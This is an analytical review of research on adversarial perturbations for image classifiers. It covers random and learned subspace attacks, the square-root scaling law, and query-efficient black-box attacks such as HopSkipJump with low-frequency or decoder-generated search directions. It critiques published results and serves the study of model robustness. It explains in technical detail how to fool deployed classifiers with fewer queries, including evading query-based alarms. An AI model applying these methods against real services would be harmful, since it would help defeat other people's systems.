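The detector also had trouble with perturbations from other networks. On MNIST at $\kappa = 40$, such perturbations fooled the model on about 95% of images, and the detector caught only 36% of them. Lu and colleagues report that only 18% were detected on CIFAR-10, but the model still classified 84% of those images correctly, so most of the perturbations were not successful attacks.

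### Which disagreements are real

The high dimension that Ma and colleagues report is compatible with the few components in the PCA studies. Perturbations can lie in a small subspace and still move images away from normal data, for example when they all lie on one line perpendicular to the data. The 25 directions of Tramèr and colleagues and the 15 components of Sitawarin and colleagues are similar in number only by coincidence. In a linear model, doubling the perturbation budget would quadruple the number of directions but leave the number of components unchanged, because the share of variance each component explains does not depend on the overall length of the perturbations.

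Adversarially trained models may well have similar weak directions at the same image, even if each model's weak directions differ from image to image. This would also reconcile two results that seem to clash. Sitawarin and colleagues compared different models at the same image and found that attacks on adversarially trained models have more in common than attacks on ordinary models. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* compared different images on the same model and found that the attacks have less in common when the model is adversarially trained.

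Ma and colleagues and Lu and colleagues, however, report different values for the same quantity, the detector's AUC on the Carlini-Wagner attack at $\kappa = 0$. Their results match on CIFAR-10, but on MNIST, with the same network and detector settings, Ma and colleagues report 99.24% and Lu and colleagues 89.19%. Lu and colleagues do not explain the gap. Their results at higher $\kappa$ are also evidence against high estimated dimension being a general property of adversarial examples.

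The gap between fully connected and convolutional digit classifiers may also be real, or it may arise only because the convolutional networks' decision boundaries are farther from the images. Even less is known about larger modern models. Sitawarin and colleagues included vision transformers among their public models but pooled them with convolutional networks, so their results give no separate count for transformers.

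## Attacks confined to random subspaces

Tramèr and colleagues used the gradient to choose directions that fool a model. Another approach is to draw a random subspace of the input space, without looking at the model, and let the attacker search only there. Finding the smallest subspace in which attacks still succeed is the closest counterpart to measuring the intrinsic dimension of training, which researchers do in random subspaces of the weights. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) worked out how the length of the perturbation depends on the dimension of the subspace. Seven years later, Godfrey and colleagues studied how the success rate of PGD depends on that dimension.

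### The square-root law

For a linear classifier $f(x) = w^\top x + b$ with $d$ input entries, the smallest $\ell_2$ perturbation that reaches the decision boundary has length $r = |f(x)|/\|w\|_2$. If the perturbation must lie in a subspace $V$ of dimension $k$, it can change the score only through $\Pi_V w$, the projection of $w$ onto $V$. The smallest perturbation in $V$ is parallel to $\Pi_V w$ and has length $|f(x)|/\|\Pi_V w\|_2$.

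To find the length of $\Pi_V w$, rotate the coordinates so that $V$ consists of the first $k$ axes. Because $V$ is random, $w$ now points in a random direction. The squares of its $d$ entries add up to $\|w\|_2^2$ and are equal on average, so the first $k$ hold a share of about $k/d$. Hence

$$\|\Pi_V w\|_2 \approx \sqrt{\frac{k}{d}}\,\|w\|_2, \qquad \|\delta_V\|_2 \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}\;r,$$

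where $\delta_V$ is the smallest successful perturbation in $V$. The approximation is close once $k$ is in the hundreds.

For ImageNet inputs, 1% of the dimensions is 1,505. A random subspace of this size retains a tenth of the gradient's length, so an attack confined to it needs ten times the $\ell_2$ norm of an unrestricted attack. The factor rises to 123 for ten random dimensions and to 388 for a single random direction, which is ordinary random noise. This explains why classifiers tolerate noise so much better than attacks. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) extends the analysis to sparse and correlated noise.

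Fawzi and colleagues tested the law on trained networks, using 1,000 images per network and a new random subspace for each image. The table shows the average measured increase in length, divided by the predicted $\sqrt{d/k}$. A value of 1 means the prediction was exact, and the second number is the standard deviation.

| Network | 1/4 of dimensions | 1/16 | 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.00 ± 0.06 | 1.01 ± 0.12 | 1.05 ± 0.34 |
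| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 ± 0.03 | 1.02 ± 0.07 | 1.10 ± 0.19 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.02 | 1.04 ± 0.06 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.03 | 1.04 ± 0.08 |

On MNIST, a subspace with 1/100 of the dimensions has only about eight, and random variation between such small subspaces would push the average slightly above 1 even for a linear classifier. This variation can't explain the 4% excess for the VGG networks, so either their boundaries bend away a little or the search missed the smallest perturbations.

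How flat does the boundary have to be? Let $\kappa$ be its curvature, defined as one over the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary everywhere, on both sides. Fawzi and colleagues prove that the law holds approximately for nonlinear classifiers if, for large $k$,

$$\kappa\, r \leq 0.2\,\frac{k}{d}.$$

With 1% of the dimensions, the radius must be at least $500r$. The perturbation is about $10r$ long, and over that distance a sphere of radius $500r$ curves away from a flat surface by $(10r)^2/(2 \cdot 500r) = 0.1r$. The same calculation gives $0.1r$ for every $k$, so the condition allows the boundary to recede by about a tenth of its original distance. Smaller subspaces require a flatter boundary because the perturbation is longer.

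Fawzi and colleagues could not measure $\kappa$ in so many dimensions, so they plotted two-dimensional slices, in which the boundaries looked nearly flat except where the regions of several classes met. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) found that the curvature at boundary points of CIFAR-10 networks was smaller within random subspaces than within subspaces built from the directions in which the boundary is closest. This helps explain why the law works so well, since an attacker in a random subspace moves mostly in the flatter directions. However, they measured curvature at single points, while $\kappa$ describes the worst point on the whole boundary.

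The subspace doesn't have to be perfectly random. Fawzi and colleagues built perturbations only from shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". These copies spanned a subspace with about 1/228 of the dimensions, for which the law predicts a perturbation 15 times the minimal length. The combination they found made the network classify the image as "pineapple", though the picture looked unchanged.

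### Budgets in other norms

Godfrey and colleagues studied attackers who control only part of a model's input, such as 50 of 500 sensor readings. They attacked a small convolutional network on MNIST, a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, using 16 steps of PGD and a new subspace for each image. In nearly all their tests, the subspace was a random selection of pixel values that the attacker could change. Only one test, on MNIST with an $\ell_2$ budget, used randomly rotated subspaces, and its results were similar.

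The attack's success rate is the model's error rate under attack, which includes images the model misclassifies even without a perturbation. The ResNet-50 had an accuracy of about 73%, so the success rate against it starts at about 27%.

For each subspace size, they plotted success against the budget $\epsilon$. The curves had the same shape but were stretched by different amounts, and they nearly coincided when plotted against

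$$\epsilon\left(\frac{\dim V}{\dim X}\right)^{1/q}, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1,$$

where $X$ is the input space and the budget limits the $\ell_p$ norm. For $\ell_2$, $q$ is 2, which gives the square root again. For $\ell_\infty$, $q$ is 1, so a subspace with 1% of the dimensions needs 100 times the budget.

The linear classifier explains the difference. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the strongest attack moves every available pixel by $\epsilon$, which changes the score by $\epsilon$ times the sum of those pixels' absolute weights. A random 1% of the pixels has on average 1% of the sum over all pixels. For a general $p$, the smallest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary has norm $|f(x)|/\|w_V\|_q$, where $w_V$ contains the weights of the available pixels. The sum of the $q$-th powers of their absolute values is on average $k/d$ of the sum over all pixels, and taking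 the $q$-th root gives the formula.

The formula breaks down at $p = 1$, where the budget limits the sum of all absolute changes. Since $1/q$ is then 0, the formula predicts that the dimension has no effect, but the most efficient $\ell_1$ attack on a linear classifier changes only the pixel with the largest weight, and a random selection usually misses that pixel. Godfrey and colleagues therefore estimate the effect of the restriction by comparing the largest weight expected among $k$ pixels with the largest expected among all $d$, assuming normally distributed weights. The table gives this estimate for ImageNet inputs, along with the formula's values for the other two norms.

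| Share of pixel values available | $\ell_1$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times the budget | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 1.3 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.1% | 1.7 times | 32 times | 1,000 times |

The $\ell_1$ column is the least reliable. On MNIST, the estimate aligned the curves for the smallest subspaces but overcorrected for somewhat larger ones. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, some curves fell at the largest budgets. A larger budget cannot make the best attack weaker, so PGD probably failed to find perturbations that existed.

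The factor of 100 for $\ell_\infty$ applies to random pixels. In a randomly rotated subspace, the attacker can still change every pixel, but not independently. For a linear classifier with normally distributed weights, a rough calculation suggests that an attacker confined to 1% of the dimensions needs between 8 and 37 times the budget required in the full space. The upper figure comes from using the best $\ell_2$ direction in the subspace, and the lower one follows because a perturbation's $\ell_2$ length is at most $\sqrt{d}$ times its largest entry.

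Random pixels can also miss the sensitive part of the input. If an attacker on the sixteen-pixel classifier gets four random pixels, there is a 27% chance that none is on the diagonal, in which case no budget is large enough for the attack to succeed. A random rotated subspace almost never misses $w$ completely. For ImageNet networks, this difference evidently averages out over thousands of pixels.

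The scaling formula also explains why success on ImageNet fell markedly only when attacks were confined to fewer than about 10% of the dimensions. An attacker whose $\ell_\infty$ budget is ten times what an attack on all the pixels needs can succeed by changing only 10% of them. With twice the necessary budget, the attacker would have to change 50%. The 10% figure therefore depends on the size of the budgets and is not a fixed property of the network.

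Godfrey and colleagues suggest that attacking $k$ dimensions of a large input is like attacking a model whose entire input has $k$ dimensions. Experiments that vary image resolution complicate this. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports that adversarial examples become easier to craft at higher resolution. On its VegSeed images, the mean squared change per pixel fell by a factor of 15 between 64 and 400 pixels a side. But the number of pixels grew by a factor of 39, so a typical perturbation became about 1.6 times larger in $\ell_2$ norm. The paper does not determine whether the effect comes from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, the data or the networks.

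### Margin and alignment

An attack confined to a non-random subspace can do much better or much worse than the square-root law predicts, depending on how much of the gradient the subspace contains. *Contrasting Adversarial Perturbations* (2024) describes the worst case. If a network's first layer is fully connected, with 784 inputs and 100 neurons, at least 684 independent input directions leave every neuron unchanged. A perturbation in the subspace spanned by these directions has no effect at any size, even though the subspace has 87% of the input dimensions.

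Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert turn this into a theorem in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, published in 2023. They consider a classifier with two classes that decides by the sign of $f(x)$, and an attacker who wants to push inputs from the positive side to the negative one. The margin of an input is

$$m(x) = \frac{f(x)}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_2},$$

which equals the distance to the boundary if $f$ is linear. The fooling rate $\mathrm{FR}(V;\epsilon)$ is the share of positive inputs that some perturbation in $V$, of length at most $\epsilon$, can push across. Their main theorem has three conditions:

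- The subspace contains at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the gradient's length, $\|\Pi_V \nabla f(x)\|_2 \geq \alpha \|\nabla f(x)\|_2$, for all but a share $\rho$ of positive inputs.
- The gradient has length at least $\beta$ for all but a share $\gamma$ of them.
- The gradient changes smoothly, by at most $L$ times the distance moved.

For any budget $\epsilon \leq \alpha\beta/L$, it then follows that

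$$\mathrm{FR}(V;\epsilon) \geq \Pr\!\left(m(x) \leq \frac{\alpha\epsilon}{2}\right) - \rho - \gamma,$$

where the probability is over positive inputs. If $V$ is random, the bound applies to the average fooling rate. In plain words, a small subspace contains successful perturbations for most inputs if it captures a fair part of most gradients and most inputs have small margins compared with the budget.

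The proof uses a single step of length $\epsilon$ along the projected gradient. Let $p = \|\Pi_V\nabla f(x)\|_2$. The step lowers the score by at least $\epsilon p - L\epsilon^2/2$, where the second term accounts for the gradient changing along the step. The budget limit ensures $L\epsilon \leq p$, so the second term is at most half the first. The score therefore falls by at least $\epsilon p/2$, which is at least $\alpha\epsilon\|\nabla f(x)\|_2/2$. This is enough to reach zero if the margin is at most $\alpha\epsilon/2$.

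The upper limit on the budget is necessary. Suppose the negative class occupies a ball and the attacker may move only along one line. From most points outside the ball, most lines miss it, so a larger budget doesn't help.

For a random subspace with 1% of the ImageNet dimensions, $\alpha$ is at least 0.09 with probability about 99.9%. The theorem then guarantees success with a budget of 22 times the margin, provided this is within the limit. Under the linear law, a factor of ten is enough. Nearly all of the difference comes from allowing the gradient to change, which doubles the required budget.

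Dohmatob and colleagues also give an example in which inputs have $d$ independent standard normal entries. Perturbations of length at most $d^{1/4}$, confined to a random subspace of $\sqrt d$ dimensions, can fool a linear classifier through the origin on about 68% of positive inputs. With $d = 150{,}528$, the subspace has 388 dimensions and the perturbation has length 20, while a typical input has length 388. This is consistent with their account of the black-box attack SimBA, which they say changes as few as 1,665 random coordinates of an ImageNet image and succeeds more than 98.6% of the time.

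### Leading directions of the gradients

An attacker who has seen gradients can choose a better subspace. Scale each gradient to length one, giving $g(x)$, and average the matrices $g(x)g(x)^\top$ over positive inputs. The eigenvalues of this average add up to 1. If the $k$ largest add up to $s_k$, their eigenvectors span a subspace that contains, on average, a share $s_k$ of a gradient's squared length. Dohmatob and colleagues prove that this subspace meets the alignment condition for every $\alpha < \sqrt{s_k}$, with

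$$\rho = \frac{1 - s_k}{1 - \alpha^2}.$$

If $s_k = 0.9$, for example, at least 87% of the inputs have half or more of their gradient's length in the subspace. This result is the theoretical basis for the singular-vector attacks on many images.

The guarantee can greatly understate how much of each gradient the leading directions contain when $s_k$ is small. In the earlier example of 100 gradients with one shared component, $s_1$ is about 0.315, and the formula guarantees that the leading direction contains half the gradient's length for only 9% of the images, although it actually contains 56% for every image. The result also depends on keeping the average gradient, which PCA would subtract, leaving nothing in the case of a linear classifier.

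Dohmatob and colleagues can prove only in special cases that real networks meet the smoothness conditions. One case is lazy training, in which a wide network learns while its weights stay close to their random starting values. For two-layer ReLU networks in this regime, with inputs of length $\sqrt d$, earlier work shows that margins stay below a constant and that gradients change little near each input. A well-aligned subspace then contains successful perturbations whose length does not grow with $d$, so they become tiny compared with the input as $d$ grows. But the proof requires $\alpha$ to exceed a fixed constant. For a random subspace with a shrinking share of the dimensions, $\alpha$ eventually falls below that constant, so the lazy-training result mainly concerns chosen subspaces.

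Their experiments cover more than the proofs. They ran PGD in random subspaces on two-layer networks with simulated data, on a fully trained LeNet that separates the digits 0 and 8, and on a ResNet for CIFAR-10. They also computed the leading eigenvector from 1,000 gradients and tested it on separate images. One eigenvalue was much larger than the rest, and the fooling rate along its eigenvector rose quickly with the perturbation budget. Adversarial training of the LeNet lowered the fooling rates only slightly.

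In every test the measured fooling rate was at least as high as the predicted lower bound. However, for the random-subspace tests, Dohmatob and colleagues calculated the bounds as if the gradient near each input were constant. The agreement shows that the linear approximation works well for these networks, but it does not extend the theorem to trained networks. The theory also does not yet cover more than two classes.

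### What a successful subspace attack implies

An attack can succeed inside a small subspace even if unconstrained perturbations do not lie in it. In a linear model, the best perturbation within a random 1% of the dimensions has a cosine of about 0.1 with the best perturbation overall, and the subspace contains only about 1% of the latter's squared length. Suppose the ImageNet input space is split into 100 random, mutually orthogonal subspaces of about 1,505 dimensions each. With a budget slightly above ten times the length of the shortest successful perturbation, nearly all of the subspaces would contain a successful perturbation, but none would contain the shortest one.

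The smallest random subspace in which an attack on a linear model typically succeeds has about $d(r/\epsilon)^2$ dimensions, which is $d$ divided by the number of orthogonal perturbations that the same budget allows. For digits with 784 pixels and a budget $\epsilon$ of five times the minimum $r$, the subspace needs about 31 dimensions, and the budget allows 25 orthogonal perturbations. Neither number measures whether gradients at different images have anything in common.

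The square-root law would be the same whether every image had the same gradient or all gradients were unrelated, because a random subspace captures the same average share of any vector. Evidence for shared low-dimensional structure therefore requires a subspace that does better than a random one of equal size. The PCA subspace that Liu and colleagues compute for ImageNet has 9,024 dimensions, and a random subspace of that size would retain 24% of a gradient's length. A learned subspace has to retain more than that on new images to show that it has captured something about the model.

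Training in a random subspace, $\theta = \theta_0 + Pz$, has no comparable norm budget, so the entries of $z$ can grow as large as necessary. With no budget and no pixel limits, an attack on a linear classifier would succeed along almost any random line, because the decision boundary is a hyperplane and almost every line crosses it. The attack's intrinsic dimension would therefore always be 1. The budget alone raises this to $d(r/\epsilon)^2$, whereas in training the intrinsic dimension depends mainly on how common good weights are. The 10% of input dimensions in Godfrey and colleagues' attacks and the 200 parameters that sufficed for RoBERTa therefore measure different properties. A fair comparison would require limiting the length of $z$ during training and measuring how the smallest workable dimension changes with the limit.

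## Black-box attacks searching a learned subspace

A random subspace contains only its proportional share of each gradient. A subspace that contained more would help a black-box attacker, who has to estimate gradients by querying the model. Queries cost money on commercial services and can set off alarms. This is the main practical use Liu and colleagues make of low-rank structure. They train a network on the gradients of a freely available model and use it to propose search directions. The resulting attack finds much smaller perturbations than the standard versions do. But black-box attacks have searched reduced spaces since 2018, and their results suggest a simpler explanation for much of the gain.

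### Why fewer dimensions can save queries

HopSkipJump is a decision-based attack, so it sees only the predicted label. It starts from an image that the model already classifies the way the attacker wants and moves it towards the original until it reaches the decision boundary. There it adds small random vectors $\delta u_1, \dots, \delta u_B$, where each $u_b$ has length one, and asks the model for a label each time. Let $\phi$ be 1 if the label is still the one the attacker wants and −1 otherwise. The estimated gradient direction is

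$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x + \delta u_b)\,u_b.$$

The attack takes a step along $\tilde g$, returns to the boundary by binary search towards the original image, and repeats.

*QEBA* (Li, Xu et al., 2020) calculates how closely the estimate aligns with the true gradient when the vectors $u_b$ are orthogonal. If $\delta$ is small, $\phi$ is the sign of the overlap between $u_b$ and the gradient direction, so every term in the sum has a small positive overlap with that direction. In $m$ dimensions, this overlap is typically about $0.8/\sqrt m$. Adding $B$ such terms gives a vector of length $\sqrt B$ with a total overlap of $0.8B/\sqrt m$, so its cosine with the true gradient is about $0.8\sqrt{B/m}$. For an ImageNet input and 100 queries, the cosine is about 0.02.

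Now suppose the attacker draws the vectors from a subspace of dimension $n$ that contains a fraction $\rho$ of the gradient's length. The expected cosine becomes

$$0.8\,\rho\,\sqrt{\frac{B}{n}},$$

which is $\rho\sqrt{m/n}$ times the value for the full space. In a random subspace $\rho$ is about $\sqrt{n/m}$, so the factor is 1 and the attacker gains nothing. Reducing the dimension helps only if the subspace is aligned with the gradient, the same condition that *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* uses to guarantee successful attacks.

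For the sixteen-pixel classifier, searching only the four diagonal pixels keeps the whole gradient while using a quarter of the dimensions, which roughly doubles the cosine between the estimated and true gradients. Searching only the top row also uses four dimensions, but it keeps half the gradient's length, so the estimate is about as poor as when searching all sixteen pixels.

Since the cosine grows with the square root of $B$, a subspace reduces the queries needed for a given accuracy by a factor of $\rho^2 m/n$. This is the subspace's share of the gradient's energy divided by its share of the dimensions. Li and colleagues report $\rho = 0.5$ with a sixteenth of the dimensions, so a quarter of the queries should be enough. (They put the cosine at around 0.06 for 100 queries, but their formula gives 0.04.)

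An estimate inside the subspace can never have a cosine above $\rho$, so a search of the full space can in principle do better with enough queries. With $\rho = 0.5$, that would take about 59,000 queries for a single estimate, far more than these attacks use.

Score-based attacks face the same problem. An early one, ZOO, estimates the gradient one pixel value at a time, using two queries for each, so a complete estimate for a 299-by-299 colour image takes more than 536,000 queries. *AutoZOOM* (Tu, Ting and colleagues, 2018) uses random directions instead and searches a smaller space. It cites convergence bounds of order $\sqrt{d/T}$ for $T$ steps in $d$ dimensions, which imply that a space with a tenth of the dimensions needs a tenth of the steps. The bounds don't guarantee that the smaller space contains a good perturbation.

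### Smooth search spaces

Tu and colleagues tried two ways of turning a short vector into a full-size perturbation. One uses the decoder, or second half, of an autoencoder trained on natural images, and the other enlarges a small image by bilinear interpolation. The decoder needed fewer queries, but the enlargement also worked well and required no training. They report at least 93% fewer queries than ZOO. That reduction comes from both the smaller space and the switch to random directions, so it overstates the effect of dimension alone.

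In *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) built noise using the discrete cosine transform, which writes each colour channel as a weighted sum of cosine waves. They drew random weights for the lowest frequencies and set the rest to zero. This smooth noise fooled a ResNet-50 more often than ordinary noise of the same length, and worked best with about the lowest 28 by 28 waves per channel, or 2,352 dimensions in total.

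They also ran the Carlini-Wagner attack inside these subspaces. The table gives the increase in perturbation length, calculated from the average squared errors they report, alongside the increase that the square-root law predicts for a random subspace of the same size.

| Waves per channel | Dimensions | Success | Increase in length | Random subspace, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 150,528 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
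| 28 × 28 | 2,352 | 100% | 1.6 times | 8 times |
| 14 × 14 | 588 | 95.5% | 2.4 times | 16 times |
| 7 × 7 | 147 | 56.0% | 2.4 times | 32 times |

The last row probably looks better than it should, because the attack failed on nearly half of the images. The second row is more reliable. In a linear model, an increase of 1.6 times means 1.6% of the dimensions hold about 40% of the gradient's energy. The low frequencies are therefore a shared subspace in the strict sense, meaning that they do far better than a random subspace of the same size. The attacker can construct this subspace without seeing any gradients.

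In black-box tests, restricting the search to low frequencies reduced the median number of queries from 4,020 to 1,128 for the boundary attack, a decision-based method, and from 22,389 to 12,444 for a targeted score-based attack. Guo and colleagues also fixed a step size that the original boundary attack keeps adjusting, so their version made one query per step instead of two. Without that change, the boundary attack's queries would have fallen by a factor of about 1.8, as in the score-based test.

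Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, tested whether the benefit comes from the smaller search space or from smoothness by restricting perturbations to equal numbers of low, middle, high or randomly chosen frequencies. They ran attacks with gradient access, and attacks that transfer perturbations from one model to another, on 1,000 ImageNet test images. Low frequencies always beat the other three sets, so smoothness made the difference at equal dimension. Low-frequency attacks also often beat the unrestricted attack against adversarially trained models, but not against ordinary ones. They didn't test attacks that estimate gradients from queries, but the formula for the cosine suggests that smoothness makes the difference there too.

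### Principal components of gradients

Li and colleagues compared three subspaces for HopSkipJump, each with 9,408 dimensions. The first contains 56-by-56 images enlarged by interpolation, and the second the 56 by 56 lowest-frequency cosine waves per channel. For the third, they computed gradients on ImageNet images, averaged them over five public models and kept the top 9,408 principal components. They report using 280,000 images from the validation set, which has only 50,000.

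The table shows how often each version brought the mean squared error below 0.001 (an $\ell_2$ distance of about 12) in targeted attacks on a ResNet-18. The attacks used 50 pairs of images, so each pair accounts for two percentage points.

| Queries | HopSkipJump | Enlarged images | Low frequencies | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 16% | 40% | 42% | 36% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 74% | 76% | 74% |
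| 20,000 | 84% | 98% | 96% | 98% |

All three subspaces help a great deal, and the differences between them are too small to interpret. Li and colleagues suspect that even 280,000 gradients are too few to find the best components in a space of 150,528 dimensions. The three subspaces may also largely coincide. If gradients have similar statistics everywhere in the image, their principal components resemble waves. If most of the gradients' energy is also at low frequencies, the strongest components are smooth.

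The low-frequency method is still in use. *GSBA$^K$* (2025), an attack on a model's top $K$ classes, samples its noise from the same 9,408 dimensions.

### Learning directions from another model

Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker has a public reference model and some auxiliary images, neither of which has to match the target. In most tests, the reference model is a DenseNet-121 and the auxiliary data are 9,000 ImageNet images that are not among those attacked. The attacker computes the reference model's gradient for every image without querying the target.

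These gradients are noisy, so Liu and colleagues also compute attribution maps, which score how much each part of an image contributes to the model's decision. Multiplying a gradient by its map gives a masked gradient that emphasises the important parts. They then train an autoencoder to rebuild both versions by minimising

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[(g_i - \hat g_i)^2 + \alpha\,(m_i - \hat m_i)^2\Big],$$

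where $g_i$ is a gradient, $m_i$ its masked version, and hats mark the rebuilt versions. In the attack itself, only the decoder is needed. It turns short random vectors into full-size ones, and these replace the random vectors in HopSkipJump or another existing attack.

The encoder halves the height and width four times, so a 224-by-224 input shrinks to a 14-by-14 grid. Liu and colleagues don't say how many channels the grid has, although this determines the number of search dimensions. With 48 channels, the search would have 9,408 dimensions, as in Li and colleagues' attack. With 512, a common choice in networks of this design, it would have 100,352, two-thirds as many as the input has.

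### Results on four classifiers

Liu and colleagues attacked 100 correctly classified images per dataset and model, drawn from 20 classes. They also tested the vision transformer on 1,000 ImageNet images. The table gives the median $\ell_2$ length of the smallest perturbation found before and after the change, with maps from the attribution method GradCAM. Sign-Opt and RamBoAttack are two other decision-based attacks. Stanford Cars is a dataset of photographs of 196 kinds of car.

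| Attack | ImageNet, vision transformer | ImageNet, EfficientNet | CUB-200, ResNet-50 | Stanford Cars, ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 1.63 → 1.07 | 2.05 → 1.40 | 2.64 → 0.82 | 2.94 → 2.51 |
| Sign-Opt | 5.57 → 1.71 | 5.32 → 2.46 | 3.05 → 0.55 | 3.09 → 2.23 |
| RamBoAttack | 1.88 → 1.10 | 2.05 → 1.32 | 2.53 → 1.04 | 2.73 → 1.79 |
| HopSkipJump, targeted | 4.14 → 2.78 | 6.50 → 5.84 | 9.14 → 3.64 | 9.62 → 6.63 |

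The perturbation got shorter in all 16 comparisons. With HopSkipJump and a budget of 2, accuracy on the bird dataset CUB-200 fell from 66% under the original attack to 20%. Three other attribution methods gave nearly the same results as GradCAM.

The original HopSkipJump took about 10,000 queries to reduce accuracy on CUB-200 to 66%, and the modified version took fewer than 1,000. Liu and colleagues describe this as a 90% reduction in queries. The comparison favours the modified version because the original attack stopped making progress at 66%.

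Liu and colleagues infer a lower rank for CUB-200 from its singular-value histogram. They attribute the large gain on that dataset to the lower rank, and the lower rank to the narrow subject matter. Stanford Cars is just as narrow and has almost the same number of classes, but HopSkipJump improved by only 15% on it. They show no histogram for the car classifier, so readers can't check whether rank predicts the gain.

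### Changing the auxiliary data and the target

To rule out overlap between the auxiliary images and the target's training data, Liu and colleagues also trained target models without the usual ImageNet pre-training. On one such CUB-200 model, the original HopSkipJump had a median of 1.81. The median fell to 0.58 with 9,000 auxiliary images from ImageNet and to 0.72 with 1,000. In another test, ImageNet images without any birds still gave a large improvement.

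Even photographs of faces from the CelebA dataset lowered the median to between 0.75 and 0.77. This reduction was more than four-fifths of that from ImageNet images, so most of what the decoder learned for attacking the bird classifier had little to do with birds. Liu and colleagues suggest that models trained on natural images share low-level features. The simplest such feature would be smoothness.

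But the auxiliary data mattered more on the vision transformer. Replacing ImageNet with Caltech-101, a smaller collection of everyday objects, raised the median from 1.07 to 1.35, halving the improvement over 1.63. A fixed set of smooth patterns would be the same whatever the auxiliary data, so smoothness is probably not the full explanation. The choice of reference model had a smaller effect, with medians between 1.24 and 1.43 for three networks.

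The attack also worked on models trained to resist perturbations. Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CUB-200 with TRADES, a form of adversarial training, using perturbations of length 5. HopSkipJump's median on this model fell from 2.95 to 0.88. The median on the ordinary ResNet-50 was 0.82 under the same attack, so the training gave almost no protection against it. A model trained on perturbations of length 5 should normally do better, so this is a weak test of whether the method defeats sound adversarial training. On two public ImageNet models with $\ell_\infty$ training, the gain was smaller, with accuracy at a budget of 4/255 falling from 58% to 47% and from 76% to 59%.

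### Does low rank explain the gain?

Liu and colleagues' comparison with principal components fits poorly with their explanation. They built a linear subspace from the same 9,000 images and the same reference model, and the attack using it performed about as well as the unmodified attack. The autoencoder did much better. By the formula for the cosine, a linear subspace that does not improve the attack contains no more of the target's gradients than a random subspace of the same size.

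However, the linear method had little chance of working in this test. Liu and colleagues report keeping 9,024 components, but if each of the 9,000 images supplied one gradient, the gradients span at most 9,000 dimensions. In that case the method discarded nothing, and the search gave the weakest directions the same weight as the strongest. Li and colleagues used about 31 times as many images, averaged the gradients over five models and kept only the strongest components. Their attack improved as much as it did with low frequencies. A linear subspace can therefore help, and the failure with 9,000 images is more likely due to the small sample than to linearity.

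Liu and colleagues attribute the autoencoder's success with the same sample to its ability to capture non-linear patterns. But its layers are also convolutional, so they apply the same small filters across the whole image. A pattern learned in one position can be used everywhere else, while principal component analysis has to learn it separately for each position. The autoencoder's advantage could come from this reuse of filters. A linear convolutional decoder would have tested this, but Liu and colleagues didn't include one.

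If the non-linearity matters, the attack does not search a "low-rank subspace". For example, a decoder might map a single number $z$ to two pixels, $(z, |z|)$. The inputs 1 and −1 give $(1,1)$ and $(-1,1)$, which span the whole plane. Their average is $(0,1)$, which the decoder cannot produce from any $z$. HopSkipJump forms such weighted averages at every iteration, so its estimates can leave the set of decoder outputs. Over many iterations, they may span far more dimensions than the decoder has inputs. The derivation from the Jacobian doesn't justify the term either, because it concerns a linear space that differs from image to image.

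### The overlap with smoothness

Smooth perturbations also have low matrix rank. Let $V$ be the 28-by-28 matrix of weights for the lowest cosine waves, and let $C$ be a 28-by-224 matrix with one wave in each row. The channel they produce is

$$X = C^\top V C.$$

Because $X$ is the product of these factors, its rank is at most 28 out of a possible 224. By the same argument, a 56-by-56 image enlarged by interpolation has a rank of at most 56. In 2018, Guo and colleagues were therefore already searching among perturbations that were low-rank before clipping, although they never described them that way.

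A low-rank perturbation need not be smooth. In a checkerboard of alternating $+1$ and $-1$, every row is a multiple of the first, so the matrix has rank one, yet it varies from pixel to pixel as fast as any pattern can. Limiting the rank is also a much weaker restriction than requiring smoothness. A 224-by-224 matrix of rank 28 has 11,760 free parameters, compared with 784 for the smooth channel. Low singular-value rank in real perturbations may thus be a by-product of smoothness. Cho and colleagues' measurements on faces suggest this, because the leading components of their perturbations were mostly smooth and the remainder was not.

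Liu and colleagues report no comparison between the new attack and a low-frequency one, though this would be an obvious check, and they do not cite Guo and colleagues, Li and colleagues, or Tu and colleagues. Their closest test uses a version of Bandits, a score-based attack, with a built-in assumption about the data. According to Li and colleagues, the Bandits paper observed that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients. If the assumption in Bandits reflects this, the baseline already favoured smooth patterns, and the decoder still reduced the median on ImageNet from 10.55 to 4.00. This suggests that the decoder provides some benefit beyond favouring smooth patterns, but a dedicated low-frequency search might have achieved much of the same reduction.

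Liu and colleagues directly compare their method with only one other low-rank method, an attack by Esmaeili and colleagues. That attack splits an image into a low-rank background and a sparse foreground, as *LSDAT* (2021) also does, and perturbs only the foreground. On 100 ImageNet images and an EfficientNet, its median was 16.33, compared with 1.40 for HopSkipJump with the decoder. Unmodified HopSkipJump reached 2.05 on the same model, so nearly all of the difference comes from using HopSkipJump. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the attack by Esmaeili and colleagues may perform adequately when very few queries are available.

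One experiment could separate the explanations. It would run HopSkipJump on the same images, with the same number of queries and search dimensions, and change only the source of the random vectors:

- the lowest cosine waves
- the same waves after one fixed shuffle of the pixel rows and another of the columns
- principal components from a large sample of gradients
- the trained decoder
- an untrained decoder of the same design

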